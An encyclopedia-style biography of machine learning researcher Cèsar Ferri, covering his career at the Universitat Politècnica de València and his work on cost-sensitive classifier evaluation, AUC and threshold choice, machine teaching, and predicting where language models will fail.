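# Cèsar Ferri: machine learning professor at the Universitat Politècnica de València

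## Career, posts and teaching in València

Cèsar Ferri Ramírez is a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), a public technical university in eastern Spain where he has studied and worked since the 1990s. His field is machine learning, the part of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples. Much of his research is about how to test such programs, and in particular how to predict where they will go wrong and how serious the mistakes will be. This matters for AI safety because people can check or overrule a system sensibly only if they have some idea when it is likely to fail.

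Ferri and his co-authors have argued that people should judge a classifier by how serious its mistakes are, and that they should be able to predict whether an AI system will succeed before they use it. They have also argued that language models became less reliable for users as the models grew larger.

A classifier is a program that learns from examples to assign each new case to a category. A bank might use one to sort loan applicants into those likely to repay and those likely to default. Each application is called an instance, as is a single question put to a language model. A benchmark is a fixed collection of instances with known answers. A system's score is usually the share of instances it got right, so two systems can have the same score while failing on quite different instances. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned from a vast amount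 of text to predict how a passage continues, and it can use this ability to answer questions, write code or hold a conversation.

### Studies and posts

Ferri completed his computer science degree at UPV in 1998, began research there in 1999 and received his doctorate there in 2003, according to *About Me*, his own page on the university's site, as of July 2026. His thesis applied declarative languages to machine learning. In these languages, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out the steps.

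He came to machine learning from the study of programming languages. His first publication, in 1999, was a Spanish-language article with María Alpuente, Germán Vidal and two others about a system for transforming programs, which means automatically rewriting them into equivalent ones. Two papers followed in 2000 on optimising programs in functional logic languages, which combine mathematical functions with logical rules. Ferri's page still lists two software tools from this work, SYNTH, which transforms functional logic programs, and CLOP, which optimises them.

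Ferri works in UPV's Department of Computer Systems and Computation (DSIC in Spanish). Since 2009 he has also been assistant dean at ETSINF, the university's school of computer science, where he is responsible for relations with companies.

Ferri's exact rank is unclear. He describes himself as a professor, while an undated UPV staff page lists him as an associate professor. Spanish public universities have two permanent civil-service ranks, *profesor titular* (usually translated as "associate professor") and the higher *catedrático*. "Professor" is often used for both, so the two descriptions may not conflict. Neither source records a promotion.

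### The department, the research groups and the foundation

Ferri holds his teaching post in DSIC, a department of the Universitat Politècnica de València. He says he has done research since 1999 in the DMIP group, which is part of the university's Valencian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (VRAIN).

ELP is an older group that, according to VRAIN, dates from 1989 and was registered by the Valencian regional government as a consolidated research group in October 2000. Its members worked mainly on languages that combine several styles of programming, and on methods for analysing and transforming programs so that they run better. They later used rule-based languages for inductive programming (learning short, readable programs from examples) and data mining (finding useful patterns in large datasets). VRAIN does not name Ferri in this history or explain how DMIP relates to ELP,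 but his own path is very similar. He started with program transformation and moved to learning programs from data within about a year.

The argument for using such languages in data mining was partly practical. Commercial tools of the time required a flat table of numbers and categories. Molecules, web pages and medical records do not fit easily into one, and forcing them in may produce a model that no longer refers to the things an expert knows about. VRAIN describes algorithms that work directly on lists, sets, graphs and documents and produce models an expert can read. Ferri published on this problem through the 2000s, with papers on measuring the distance between structured objects and on generalising from them.

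Outside the university, Ferri is a member of ValgrAI, the Valencian Graduate School and Research Network of Artificial Intelligence. ValgrAI is a non-profit foundation that coordinates postgraduate training and research in AI. The foundation's members are the Valencian government, several companies and the region's five public universities, including UPV.

### A long collaboration

Ferri is the sole author of only two of the 113 items listed under his name in April 2025 on dblp, a standard index of computer science publications. They are a short 2004 article on learning declarative models and a 2016 conference paper on identifying a sport from GPS tracks. The rest is joint work, so it is hard to say which ideas are specifically his. The table lists the co-authors who matter most for what follows.

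| Co-author | First joint item | Joint items to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| José Hernández-Orallo | 2000 | 84 |
| María José Ramírez-Quintana | 2000 | 58 |
| Fernando Martínez-Plumed | 2010 | 29 |
| Peter Flach | 2002 | 16 |
| Jan Arne Telle | 2019 | 7 |

These totals are slightly higher than the number of separate projects, because a preprint and its published version count as two items. They also include *Beyond the Imitation Game*, a benchmark for language models with hundreds of authors, including Ferri and three of the people in the table. Ferri and Hernández-Orallo published together every year from 2000 to 2024, and Hernández-Orallo co-authored all 24 of Ferri's items from 2008 to 2014.

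The partnership began with three papers in 2000 by Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana on how a computer could learn functional logic programs, or concepts written in that form, from data. Two systems date from these years. FLIP learns functional logic programs from examples. SMILES ("Stunning Multi-purpose Integrated LEarning System"), which the three presented with Vicent Estruch in 2002, is a more general learning system.

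Peter Flach, a machine learning researcher at the University of Bristol, began working with Ferri and Hernández-Orallo in 2002. The three wrote a paper on using a measure called AUC to build decision trees, which classify cases through a branching series of questions. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. From then on, evaluating classifiers was one of Ferri's main subjects. In August 2004 he, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Nicolas Lachiche edited the proceedings of the first workshop on ROC analysis in artificial intelligence, held in València. ROC analysis is the study of the trade-off between a classifier's missed cases and its false alarms as the user raises or lowers the score required for a yes. Flach and the Valencian researchers returned to the subject in several papers between 2011 and 2013, and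 Ferri was first author of another in 2019, on setting decision thresholds under uncertainty.

Fernando Martínez-Plumed worked with Ferri from 2010, at first on learning systems that build up knowledge over time and forget what they no longer need, and later on fairness, data science methods and language models. In 2019, Jan Arne Telle, of the University of Bergen in Norway, brought an interest in machine teaching, the problem of choosing the smallest set of examples from which a learner will identify a concept. He began to publish on it with Ferri and Hernández-Orallo.

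Ferri has published increasingly on language models since 2021. That year Ferri and three others presented a paper at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, on whether these models prefer simple explanations. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2023, with fifteen authors, and *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* appeared in *Nature* in 2024. Ferri is fifth of six authors on the *Nature* paper, after Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and Yael Moros-Daval and before Hernández-Orallo. Author order is only a rough guide to who did what, but the first author in this field has usually done most of the hands-on work, so Ferri was probably not the main contributor.

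Ferri has also been publishing with a wider group of people. Hernández-Orallo is a co-author on only four of the twelve items that dblp lists for 2024. Several of the others come from Ferri's work with Telle and Brigt Håvardstun on explaining how a program classifies time series, which are sequences of measurements such as hourly sensor readings. Another index, CSAuthors' *Cèsar Ferri* page, lists at least 119 papers up to 2025. The newer ones include papers on a platform for testing language models in board games and a tool for obscuring sensitive text in video.

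### Courses and the textbook

UPV lists Ferri as teaching undergraduate and postgraduate courses. He teaches a project course and a course on integrating and preparing data in the undergraduate degree in data science. At master's level, he teaches an introduction to data science in the information management degree and social media mining in a software systems degree. He also teaches data science and systems programming in a postgraduate diploma.

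The course on preparing data is close to his research. Before training a classifier, someone has to put dates into one format, split names from surnames and repair tables that came from different offices. Between 2018 and 2021 Ferri worked with Lidia Contreras Ochando, Hernández-Orallo and others on programs that learn such transformations by inductive programming, and in 2023 he and four colleagues published a study of whether language models could make these transformations. He also co-wrote a 2021 review of CRISP-DM, a standard description of the stages of a data mining project, twenty years after its introduction. The course on social media mining is related to his research too, through a 2017 paper on the statistics of Twitter hashtags.

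Ferri co-wrote *Introducción a la minería de datos*, which he describes as one of the first books on data mining in Spanish. In 2022 he directed a university extension diploma in artificial intelligence under Samsung Innovation Campus, the company's training programme. In 2024 he, Jorge Vázquez Mendoza and Carlos Monserrat published an analysis of how students procrastinate in an open online language course.

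### Work for government and industry

In 2021 and 2022 Ferri directed UPV's chair in artificial intelligence applied to public administration. Such chairs in Spain are normally sponsored programmes of research and outreach, so directing one does not imply a change in his academic rank.

He had already worked on the subject in 2018, when Martínez-Plumed, Juan Carlos Casamayor, Ferri and two others presented SALER, a data science system for detecting and preventing corruption in public administration, at a set of workshops. Such a system can make errors with very different consequences, a problem that recurs in Ferri's papers on classifiers. A false alarm can put an honest official under suspicion and waste an investigator's week, while a missed case can let public money disappear, but a simple count of errors gives both the same weight.

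In more recent work on administration, published in 2024, Hugo Sánchez-Navalón, Monserrat, Darío Garigliotti and Ferri evaluated the performance and trustworthiness of retrieval-augmented generation for writing administrative text. In this method, a program searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the request.

Ferri's industrial work has mostly been in Norway. Garigliotti, Bjarte Johansen, Jakob Vigerust Kallestad, Seong-Eun Cho and Ferri presented EquinorQA at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2024. EquinorQA uses large language models to answer questions over proprietary data. Equinor is Norway's largest energy company. A company's private documents are a hard case for a language model because they are unlikely to have been in its training data and outsiders cannot easily check its answers against them.

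Equinor is also a partner, with the Norwegian energy company Eviny, in "Machine Teaching for Explainable AI", a project that the University of Bergen's informatics department runs jointly with VRAIN. The idea is to explain a classifier to a person as a good teacher would explain a rule, by picking a few examples that make it clear. Ferri, Telle and their colleagues have published on the difficulty of teaching a person who does not know which features of an example are irrelevant.

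Ferri's other applied papers cover unrelated topics, though most serve some public purpose. Contreras Ochando and Ferri built airVLC, an application that forecasts urban air pollution and accounts for wind when estimating levels between measuring stations. Ferri has also worked on planning cycle networks, detecting events in recordings of trainee surgeons and, in 2025, using images to find microfibres in wastewater sludge.

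### Current roles

As of July 2026, Ferri was still in his DSIC post, on the DMIP team and in charge of the computing school's relations with companies. He is a member of ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. ELLIS's page *Cèsar Ferri* lists automated machine learning and robust and trustworthy machine learning as his research areas, and explainable AI, education, social good and the green transition among his other interests. He has served on the programme committees that select papers for NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and most of the other large conferences in the field.

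Ferri also sits on the steering committee of the International Joint Conference on Learning and Reasoning (IJCLR) and lists himself as an organiser of its 2026 meeting. The conference brings together researchers who combine learning and logic, including those in inductive logic programming, the field in which he presented some of his earliest papers with Hernández-Orallo and Ramírez-Quintana.

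## Judging classifiers by the cost of their mistakes

For about two decades, Ferri's main argument was that accuracy, the share of cases a classifier gets right, is a poor guide to whether anyone should use the classifier. Accuracy ignores how serious each mistake is, and it measures performance only under the conditions of the test. A hospital that adopts a screening program, for example, may see far fewer sick patients than the test data contained.

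Ferri's doctoral thesis already dealt with cost. *Multi-paradigm learning of declarative models* (2004), a three-page summary of the thesis, describes methods for learning accurate and comprehensible functional logic programs and decision trees while minimising "the costs of generation and the costs of application". These are roughly the effort of producing a model and the burden of using it, including the harm from its errors.

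The FLIP system took examples written as equations and searched for a short program that reproduced them. Given sums such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 1 = 3, it would look for general rules for addition. SMILES learned decision trees, and it let researchers swap one way of building a tree for another while keeping everything else the same.

### Scores, thresholds and AUC

Suppose a classifier gives two positive cases scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three negative cases scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive case has the higher score in five of the six possible positive-negative pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6. Unlike the AUC, accuracy and cost depend on the decision threshold, which is the lowest score at which the classifier predicts positive.

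| Threshold | Missed positives | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | Cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 4/5 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3/5 | 11 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 4/5 | 10 | 1 |

If misses are the costlier mistake, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 cuts the total cost from 11 to 1. Accuracy rises only from 3/5 to 4/5, and it is also 4/5 at a threshold of 0.7, where the total cost is 10.

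### Growing decision trees by AUC

A decision tree sorts cases into endpoints called leaves, and every case in a leaf gets the same answer. Normally the learning program labels each leaf with the class that was more common there in training, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. In 2002 Ferri, Flach and Hernández-Orallo, in *Learning Decision Trees Using the Area Under the ROC Curve*, proposed leaving the leaves unlabeled until the costs are known.

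A decision tree with n leaves and two classes has 2ⁿ possible labellings, too many to compare one by one when the tree is large. Ferri and his co-authors proved that a set of just n + 1 labellings always includes the one with the lowest cost on the training data, whatever each kind of mistake costs. The set is built by ranking the leaves by their share of positives, then labelling none of them positive, then only the top leaf, then the top two, and so on.

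Their example has three leaves, with 5 positives and 1 negative, 4 positives and 2 negatives, and 3 positives and 5 negatives. This cuts the eight possible labellings to four, and the costs determine which one to use. If correct answers cost nothing, a leaf should be labelled positive when its share of positives is at least the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. With equal costs, the cutoff is 1/2, so the first two leaves are labelled positive. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cutoff falls to 1/11 and all three leaves are labelled positive.

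The n + 1 labellings also trace out a ROC curve, so the tree as a whole has an AUC (about 0.72 in this example). The next step was to use AUC while growing the tree. At each point a learning program has to decide which question to ask next, and the usual methods choose the one that leaves the purest groups. The new criterion, AUCsplit, chooses the question whose resulting groups have the highest AUC. For a question with two possible answers this is

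AUCsplit = ½ (1 + p₁/p − n₁/n),

where p and n are the positives and negatives before the split, and p₁ and n₁ are those in the group with the higher share of positives. Splitting 10 positives and 10 negatives into groups of 8 and 2 and of 2 and 8 gives 0.8. Splitting 16 positives and 4 negatives into two groups of 8 and 2 gives 0.5, the same as guessing. The groups are equally pure in both cases, so purity after the split cannot show that the second question was useless.

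Ferri and colleagues tested the idea in SMILES on 25 public datasets. They first compared four standard criteria, which had very similar accuracy, but their average AUCs ranged from 71% to 86%. They then compared AUCsplit with the best of the four, Gain Ratio, over 100 training runs per dataset. AUCsplit had a significantly better AUC on 11 datasets, a worse one on 3 and no clear difference on 11. Its accuracy was better on 8 datasets, worse on 4 and tied on 13.

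AUCsplit's average AUC was only slightly higher than Gain Ratio's, at 86.2% against 85.8%. Its one very bad result was on a hepatitis dataset with only 83 cases, where its AUC was 63.5% against 85.1% for Gain Ratio.

A further test on six datasets in which one class was rare better supports the argument about changing conditions. When the test data had the same class proportions as the training data, AUCsplit's average accuracy was 98.5% and Gain Ratio's was 98.0%. When the researchers swapped the proportions, so that the rare class became the common one, the averages fell to 91.4% and 87.8%. Most of this 3.6-point gap came from three datasets, and AUCsplit did slightly worse on two others.

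All of this assumed two classes. With three classes, there are six kinds of mistake instead of two, and the ROC curve becomes a surface in more dimensions. In *Volume Under the ROC Surface for Multi-class Problems*, Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and Salido (2003) studied how to compute the volume under that surface exactly and how good the available approximations were.

### Passing on the doubtful cases

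A classifier that uses a threshold assigns a class to every case, even the doubtful ones. In *Delegating Classifiers* (2004), Ferri, Flach and Hernandez-Orallo proposed that a classifier should classify only the cases it can handle reliably and pass the rest to another classifier.

Giraud-Carrier (2022) describes the procedure in *Combining Base-Learners into Ensembles*. A first classifier is trained on all the examples, and its confidence in each prediction is the probability it gives to the predicted class. It keeps the examples above a confidence threshold, which is chosen so that it keeps a set fraction of them, say half. The rest become the training set for a second classifier, which therefore specialises in the cases where the first had low confidence. More classifiers can be added in the same way until no examples remain or the chain reaches a set length.

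The fraction can apply to all the examples together or to each class separately. Setting it by class matters when one class is rare, because nearly all of a classifier's confident predictions may be for the common class.

The first classifier labels a new case if its confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the case to the next classifier. In the two-classifier version, if the second classifier's confidence is also too low, the case returns to the first classifier, whose prediction is used.

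The researchers compared delegation with bagging, in which many models trained on random samples of the data vote on each case, and with boosting, in which each new model is trained to correct the errors of earlier ones. Delegation was "not far behind" in accuracy, but it saved computation because each classifier had fewer examples to learn from than the one before. Only one classifier decided each case, so a person could still follow the reasoning, which is hard when many models vote. The researchers could also simplify the combined system by removing the parts of a classifier that only led to delegation.

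In *Cautious Classifiers*, also from 2004, Ferri and Hernández-Orallo considered classifiers that can abstain. Whether abstaining is worthwhile again depends on the costs. Suppose a miss costs 10, a false alarm 1 and a referral to a human expert 0.5, and let p be the probability that a case is positive. Answering yes has an expected cost of 1 − p, and answering no has an expected cost of 10p. Referral has the lowest expected cost when p is between 0.05 and 0.5. The best answer is no below that range and yes above it.

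Delegating and declining both rely on the classifier's own confidence, so a classifier with high confidence in its wrong predictions will keep the cases it should delegate or decline. Ferri's later work on assessors uses a separate model to predict failure.

### Which measures agree

By the late 2000s researchers had many alternatives to accuracy but little idea how they were related. In 2009 Ferri, Hernández-Orallo and R. Modroiu published an experimental comparison of 18 of them. They calculated how strongly each pair of measures correlated, both in the values they gave and in how they ranked models. If two measures nearly always rank models in the same order, it hardly matters which one a researcher reports.

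*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) later summarised the results by grouping the measures into three families. One, which includes accuracy, depends only on the final yes or no. Another, which includes AUC, assesses whether positives rank above negatives. The third assesses whether the scores are good probabilities. It includes the Brier score, the average squared gap between the score and the truth (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative). For the five cases above, the Brier score is 0.166.

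Correlations can show that measures disagree, but not which one a user should trust. The 2011 preprint and its final version, *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012), showed mathematically that the right measure depends on how the user will set the threshold.

### How the threshold determines the measure

The theory covers two classes. It assumes that correct answers cost nothing and that the cost of a mistake depends only on the true class of the case. Let c be the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm, so that c is 10/11 when a miss costs 10 and a false alarm 1. Let π₀ and π₁ be the proportions of positives and negatives. The loss at threshold t is

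Q(t; c) = 2 [c π₀ × miss rate + (1 − c) π₁ × false-alarm rate].

The factor of 2 makes the loss equal to the ordinary error rate when the two costs are equal. At the time of testing, c may be unknown. The authors therefore averaged the loss over all values of c from 0 to 1, treating each as equally likely:

L = ∫₀¹ Q(T(c); c) dc.

Here T is what they called a threshold choice method, a rule that sets a threshold for each value of c. Different rules turn the same integral into different well-known measures.

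| How the user sets the threshold | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Same threshold whatever the costs | 1 − accuracy |
| At random within the range of scores | Mean absolute error |
| From the costs, treating scores as probabilities (score-driven) | Brier score |
| At random, by the share of cases to call positive | π₀π₁(1 − 2AUC) + 1/2 |
| So that the share called positive equals c (rate-driven) | π₀π₁(1 − 2AUC) + 1/3 |
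| At the best possible point for each c | Refinement loss |

Mean absolute error is the average gap between score and truth, without squaring. Refinement loss is the part of the Brier score that remains after correcting the scores to match observed frequencies. In the table, it refers to the model after the dents in its ROC curve are smoothed out.

The result for accuracy holds because the miss rate and false-alarm rate do not change with c when the threshold is fixed. Since c and 1 − c both average 1/2, the average loss reduces to the error rate.

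One example illustrates the Brier result. Under the score-driven rule, the classifier predicts positive when the score is at least 1 − c, so it misses a positive with a score of 0.4 whenever c is below 0.6. The loss from a miss is 2c, and integrating this from c = 0 to c = 0.6 gives 0.36. This equals (1 − 0.4)², the squared gap between the score and the true label of 1. The same calculation works for negatives.

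The two AUC formulas differ by exactly 1/6 for any model, good or bad. This difference is how much a user gains, on this scale, by knowing the costs and adjusting the share of yes answers to them.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues illustrated the practical consequences by testing two models on the same data. Model A was a naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent, and model B was a decision tree. Lower losses are better.

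| Threshold rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Score-driven | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Rate-driven | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A ranked cases better than B, with an AUC of 0.791 against 0.671, but its scores were poor probabilities. A user who relied only on the ranking would get the lowest loss in the table with A, but one who treated the scores as probabilities would do better with B. It therefore makes little sense to compare the models before deciding how to set the threshold.

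The 2011 version ends with advice on which measure to use. Accuracy is suitable if the threshold is fixed or the tester already knows the conditions of use. If the costs will be known only when the model is in use, the authors recommend the Brier score for models with reliable probabilities, and AUC for models where only the ranking is reliable, or refinement loss if there is also enough good data to find the best thresholds. If the costs will never be known, the remaining options are mean absolute error and AUC. Ferri's website lists R scripts for plotting how the loss changes with the costs under different threshold rules.

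The weakest assumption is that all values of c are equally likely. A bank knows that missing a fraud usually costs more than rechecking an honest payment, so it has no reason to care how a model performs when the opposite is true. The 2012 version acknowledges that the assumption may be unrealistic in many particular situations and treats it as a reference standard.

### The dispute with David Hand

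The work on thresholds was partly a response to the statistician David Hand, who argued in 2009 that AUC was "fundamentally incoherent in terms of misclassification costs". Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri restated his argument and then replied to it in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011).

Hand began with a user who always picks the best threshold for their costs. Each threshold then corresponds to a value of c that depends on how the model spreads out its scores. AUC averages over thresholds, so it also averages over costs, with different weights for different models. Hand showed that the expected loss is 4π₀π₁(1 − AUC) only under these model-dependent weights. He compared this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres. How likely a miss is to be expensive depends on the hospital or bank, and should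 not change with the model being tested.

Flach and colleagues accepted the derivation but rejected its assumption that users choose the best threshold. Users may not know how to find it, and the best threshold on one set of data may not be the best on the next. They instead set the threshold to the score of a case picked at random from the data, with c drawn separately and uniformly. The expected loss is then 2π₀π₁(1 − AUC) + (π₀² + π₁²)/2, which is the random-share formula in the table written another way. The weights on costs are the same for every model, which removes Hand's objection.

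This also gives AUC a simple meaning. The mean of the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives depends on where the threshold is set, and AUC is a rescaled average of that mean over every place the threshold could go.

This is only a partly convincing defence of AUC, because hardly anyone sets a threshold by picking a case at random. The rate-driven result is stronger, since it derives AUC from a rule that uses the costs. But that rule can be odd too. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, it classifies 91% of cases as positive, even if only 1% are. Ferri and his co-authors have a version that avoids this problem by combining costs with class proportions.

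The two sides were closer than the first exchange suggested. The 2011 preprint presented its results as vindicating AUC, "contrary to recent claims in the literature". In the journal version, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wrote that Hand had objected to AUC only for optimal thresholds, and had himself noted that AUC could be consistent with other ways of choosing thresholds. They now blamed machine learning researchers for widely misreading his papers.

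They still disagreed about what to use when thresholds are optimal. Hand had proposed a new measure, H, which gives most weight to cases where the two kinds of mistake cost about the same. Flach and colleagues showed that H was a variation on the area under the cost curve, which Chris Drummond and Robert Holte had already introduced. Unlike that measure, H depends on how common each class is, and it also weights costs differently. Hand thought the dependence necessary, because the harm a classifier does depends on how many cases of each class it is used on. Flach and his co-authors preferred to treat class proportions as part of the conditions of use, which can vary along with the costs. They considered Hand's weighting arbitrary, but claimed only that their own uniform weighting was no more so. The choice matters because AUC, H and the area under the cost curve can each rank a different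 model first.

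## From testing classifiers to predicting what AI systems can do

The theory of thresholds covers programs that do one job and give one of two answers. A language model may be asked to convert a date, draft a letter and answer a medical question, and nobody can list in advance how serious each possible mistake would be. Around 2021 Ferri and his colleagues began to ask what such a system can do, and on which instances of a task it will succeed. They came to believe that people should be able to anticipate where an AI system will succeed before they rely on it.

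Hernández-Orallo had worked on measuring machine intelligence since the late 1990s. According to CSER, a University of Cambridge research centre on existential risk, he defends a more integrated way of evaluating natural and artificial intelligence in his book *The Measure of All Minds* (2017). Ferri co-wrote an analysis of intelligence tests that year. Unlike a benchmark score, which describes performance on that benchmark, intelligence tests aim to measure an ability that carries over to other tasks.

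### Teaching with very few examples

Researchers in machine teaching used to measure how hard a concept is to teach by counting the examples a learner needs. In 2019 Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri proposed adding up the lengths of the examples instead, and called the total the teaching size. The pairs (0, 1) and (010101, 1) each count as one example, but the first is two bits long and the second seven.

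Their learner always chooses the shortest program that fits the examples. The teacher looks for the shortest set of examples that leads this learner to the right program. Suppose the programs are written in P3, a tiny language with seven instructions that works on a row of cells, each holding 0, 1 or a blank. The one-instruction program "o" prints the current cell, so it prints the first character of any input. To teach this program, the teacher needs only one example, input 0 and output 0, which has a teaching size of two bits.

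In the four-instruction program "o+oo", "o" prints the current cell and "+" moves the cell to the next value in the cycle 0, 1, blank. If the input starts with 0, the program prints 0, changes the cell to 1 and prints it twice, giving 011. If the input starts with 1, it prints 1 and then only blanks. One example, input 0 and output 011, is enough for the ideal learner, because no shorter program fits that example. A person would probably not guess from it what the program does with an input of 1. Teaching this way works only if teacher and learner agree on what counts as simple.

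In *Think Big, Teach Small* (2021), Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón, Ferri and a fourth author tested whether language models pick up a preference for simple explanations from reading text. They used eight P3 programs, choosing one at random for each length from one to eight instructions. The learners first saw the minimal set of one to three examples, then two more, then another three. At each stage, they had to give the output for the same five new inputs.

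The researchers compared GPT-2 and four sizes of GPT-3, both made by OpenAI, with 30 volunteers and two inductive programming systems, MagicHaskeller and Louise. The largest GPT-3 had the highest average accuracy at every stage. Louise came next, followed by the volunteers and GPT-2 at about the same level, and MagicHaskeller was last. Eight odd rules and 30 unpaid volunteers are a thin basis for ranking people against machines, but the researchers also ran the largest GPT-3 on 300 concepts, with these accuracies:

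| Examples shown | 1–2 instructions | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal set | 37% | 20% | 7% | 10% |
| Minimal set plus 2 | 47% | 39% | 19% | 19% |
| Minimal set plus 5 | 75% | 47% | 30% | 22% |

The ideal learner would score 100% in the first row, so what is simple for GPT-3 only partly matches what is simple in P3. Still, accuracy mostly falls as the programs get longer. Program length is a property of the task, and someone who knows it can roughly predict GPT-3's success without running GPT-3.

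There was less evidence that larger models prefer simplicity more strongly. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues found no steady improvement with size, although the largest model did best on the easiest concepts. They also did not get GPT-3 to explain the rules well, even when its answers were right. In 2025 the group extended this work to vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, in a paper on identifying drawings.

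### Data wrangling

In a more practical test, Jaimovitch-López, Ferri and colleagues (2022) tried GPT-3 on five sets of problems in data wrangling, the kind of data preparation that Ferri also teaches. Their paper, *Can language models automate data wrangling?*, appeared online in December 2022 and in the 2023 volume of the journal *Machine Learning*.

The largest set had 117 tasks on dates, emails, names, phone numbers, times, units and free text, with 32 instances of each. The researchers showed GPT-3 between zero and ten worked examples and counted only exact matches as correct. Accuracy jumped with the first example and levelled off at about nine examples. Emails were the easiest domain and units the hardest. GPT-3 could pull "cl" or "56.77" out of "56.77cl", but it did much worse at converting milligrams to grams, which requires arithmetic.

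On 26 of the problems, with one worked example each, GPT-3 was competitive with FlashFill, the tool built into Microsoft Excel, but did worse than a system that Contreras Ochando, Ferri and others had built using inductive programming. That system first identifies the type of data and then picks suitable operations.

The results on the other four sets, all for the largest GPT-3, varied much more. A perfect score is 1.

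| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Naming the type of data in a column | 0.2 or 0.7, depending on the wording |
| Telling ordered categories from unordered ones | 0.83 with the better wording |
| Finding anomalies among numbers | 0.16 (median) |
| Finding anomalies among categories | 0.35 |
| Filling in missing values in specialised databases | 0.48 with no examples, 0.80 with nine |

The marking partly explains some of the low scores. GPT-3 lost the point if it called a column of places "town" when the expected answer was "city". For numbers, the "correct" anomalies came from a statistical rule that ignores what the numbers mean. But the jump from 0.2 to 0.7 came from asking for the "semantic type" of a column instead of its "domain", and few users would know to do that. Ferri and his co-authors concluded that GPT-3 was a powerful tool for a wide range of these tasks, but that reliability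 was still a problem.

The group also contributed an extended version of the 117-task set to BIG-bench, the collaborative benchmark described in *Beyond the Imitation Game*. BIG-bench researchers then evaluated Google's models on it and released the results for each instance.

### Predicting failure before running the model

Ferri's delegating and cautious classifiers used their own confidence to decide which cases to answer. A language model can do something similar, but it has to be run first, which uses computation. An assessor predicts the result before the model runs. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed set out the general idea in a 2022 paper. In the same year, Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues built an assessor for language models doing data wrangling, which they described in *Reject Before You Run*. Ferri was the fourth of five authors on that paper.

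The researchers started from about 232,000 past results, 146,000 from GPT-3 and 86,000 from 22 Google models. Each result recorded the model, the prompt and whether the answer was right. They described the model by features such as its number of parameters, a measure of its size. They described each piece of text in the prompt by 54 yes-or-no features, such as whether it contained a digit or an @ sign. A prompt with two worked examples has five pieces of text (two inputs, two outputs and the new input), so it has 270 of these features.

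They then trained a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees, to predict from these features whether the answer would be right. They used about 194,000 results for training and kept the rest for testing. They kept each test instance out of the training data for every model, so that the assessor could not just memorize which questions were hard.

For GPT-3, the assessor's AUC was 0.916, against 0.929 for GPT-3's own confidence. The assessor's Brier score was also slightly worse, at 0.135 against 0.110. This is a good result for a program that needs only about 1,450 comparisons per prediction and does not use GPT-3's answer.

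The researchers then tried skipping every query to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This removed 5,340 queries, nearly 22% of the total, and saved roughly the same share of the computation. GPT-3 had failed on 5,114 of them, 46% of all its failures, and had answered the other 226 correctly, about 1.6% of all its correct answers. It answered 69% of the remaining queries correctly, compared with 55% of the full set.

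Nearly a third of the answers that got through were therefore still wrong. A 1% threshold saves money on hopeless queries, but someone worried about errors would need a much higher one. As with a classifier, the right threshold depends on the costs. If a correct answer is worth 10 cents and a query costs 1 cent, asking is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 10%. If a wrong answer also does 10 cents of damage, the chance has to be above 55%.

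### Predictable AI

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which Ferri co-wrote, turned this approach into a research programme. It defines AI predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate the "key validity indicators" of present and future AI ecosystems. A validity indicator is any measurable outcome that matters, such as correctness, safety, fairness or energy use. An ecosystem can range from one person asking a chatbot a question to all of AI over several years.

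The paper's main example is six self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5%. System A's results depend on how winding the road is, and system B's on how foggy it is. For two others, predicting the results requires both facts. The last two show no simple pattern, so a passenger would have only the average to help decide whether to take the train instead, whereas with system A they could check a map.

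In the simplest case, the authors define the unpredictability of a system as

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)].

Here p̂ is a predictor that estimates how likely each outcome V is, given the instance i, the system s and the user u. S is a penalty, such as the Brier score, for the gap between the forecast and the actual outcome v. E averages the penalty over cases, and the minimum selects the best predictor available within a given budget. If a system succeeds at random 70% of the time, the best forecast is always 0.7, and more computing power cannot reduce the average penalty below 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

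Because Q depends on which predictors are available, a system can be predictable for an engineer with detailed test results and unpredictable for a customer without them.

The paper considers three kinds of predictor:

- **People** can avoid questions they expect a system to get wrong, or throw out answers they distrust. The group's 2024 *Nature* study looked at how well they do this.
- **The system itself** can estimate its own chance of success. However, tuning on human feedback can make these estimates worse, and a system trained to predict its own success may sacrifice some performance to do so.
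- **A separate model**, such as an assessor, can learn from test results, including those of other systems.

A prediction can be made before the system runs, or after it answers but before anyone uses the answer. Predicting afterwards is easier because the answer provides evidence, but by then the resources needed to produce it have already been used. Other predictions concern the more distant future, such as how well a model that hasn't been trained yet will perform, or how dependent a user will become on a chatbot.

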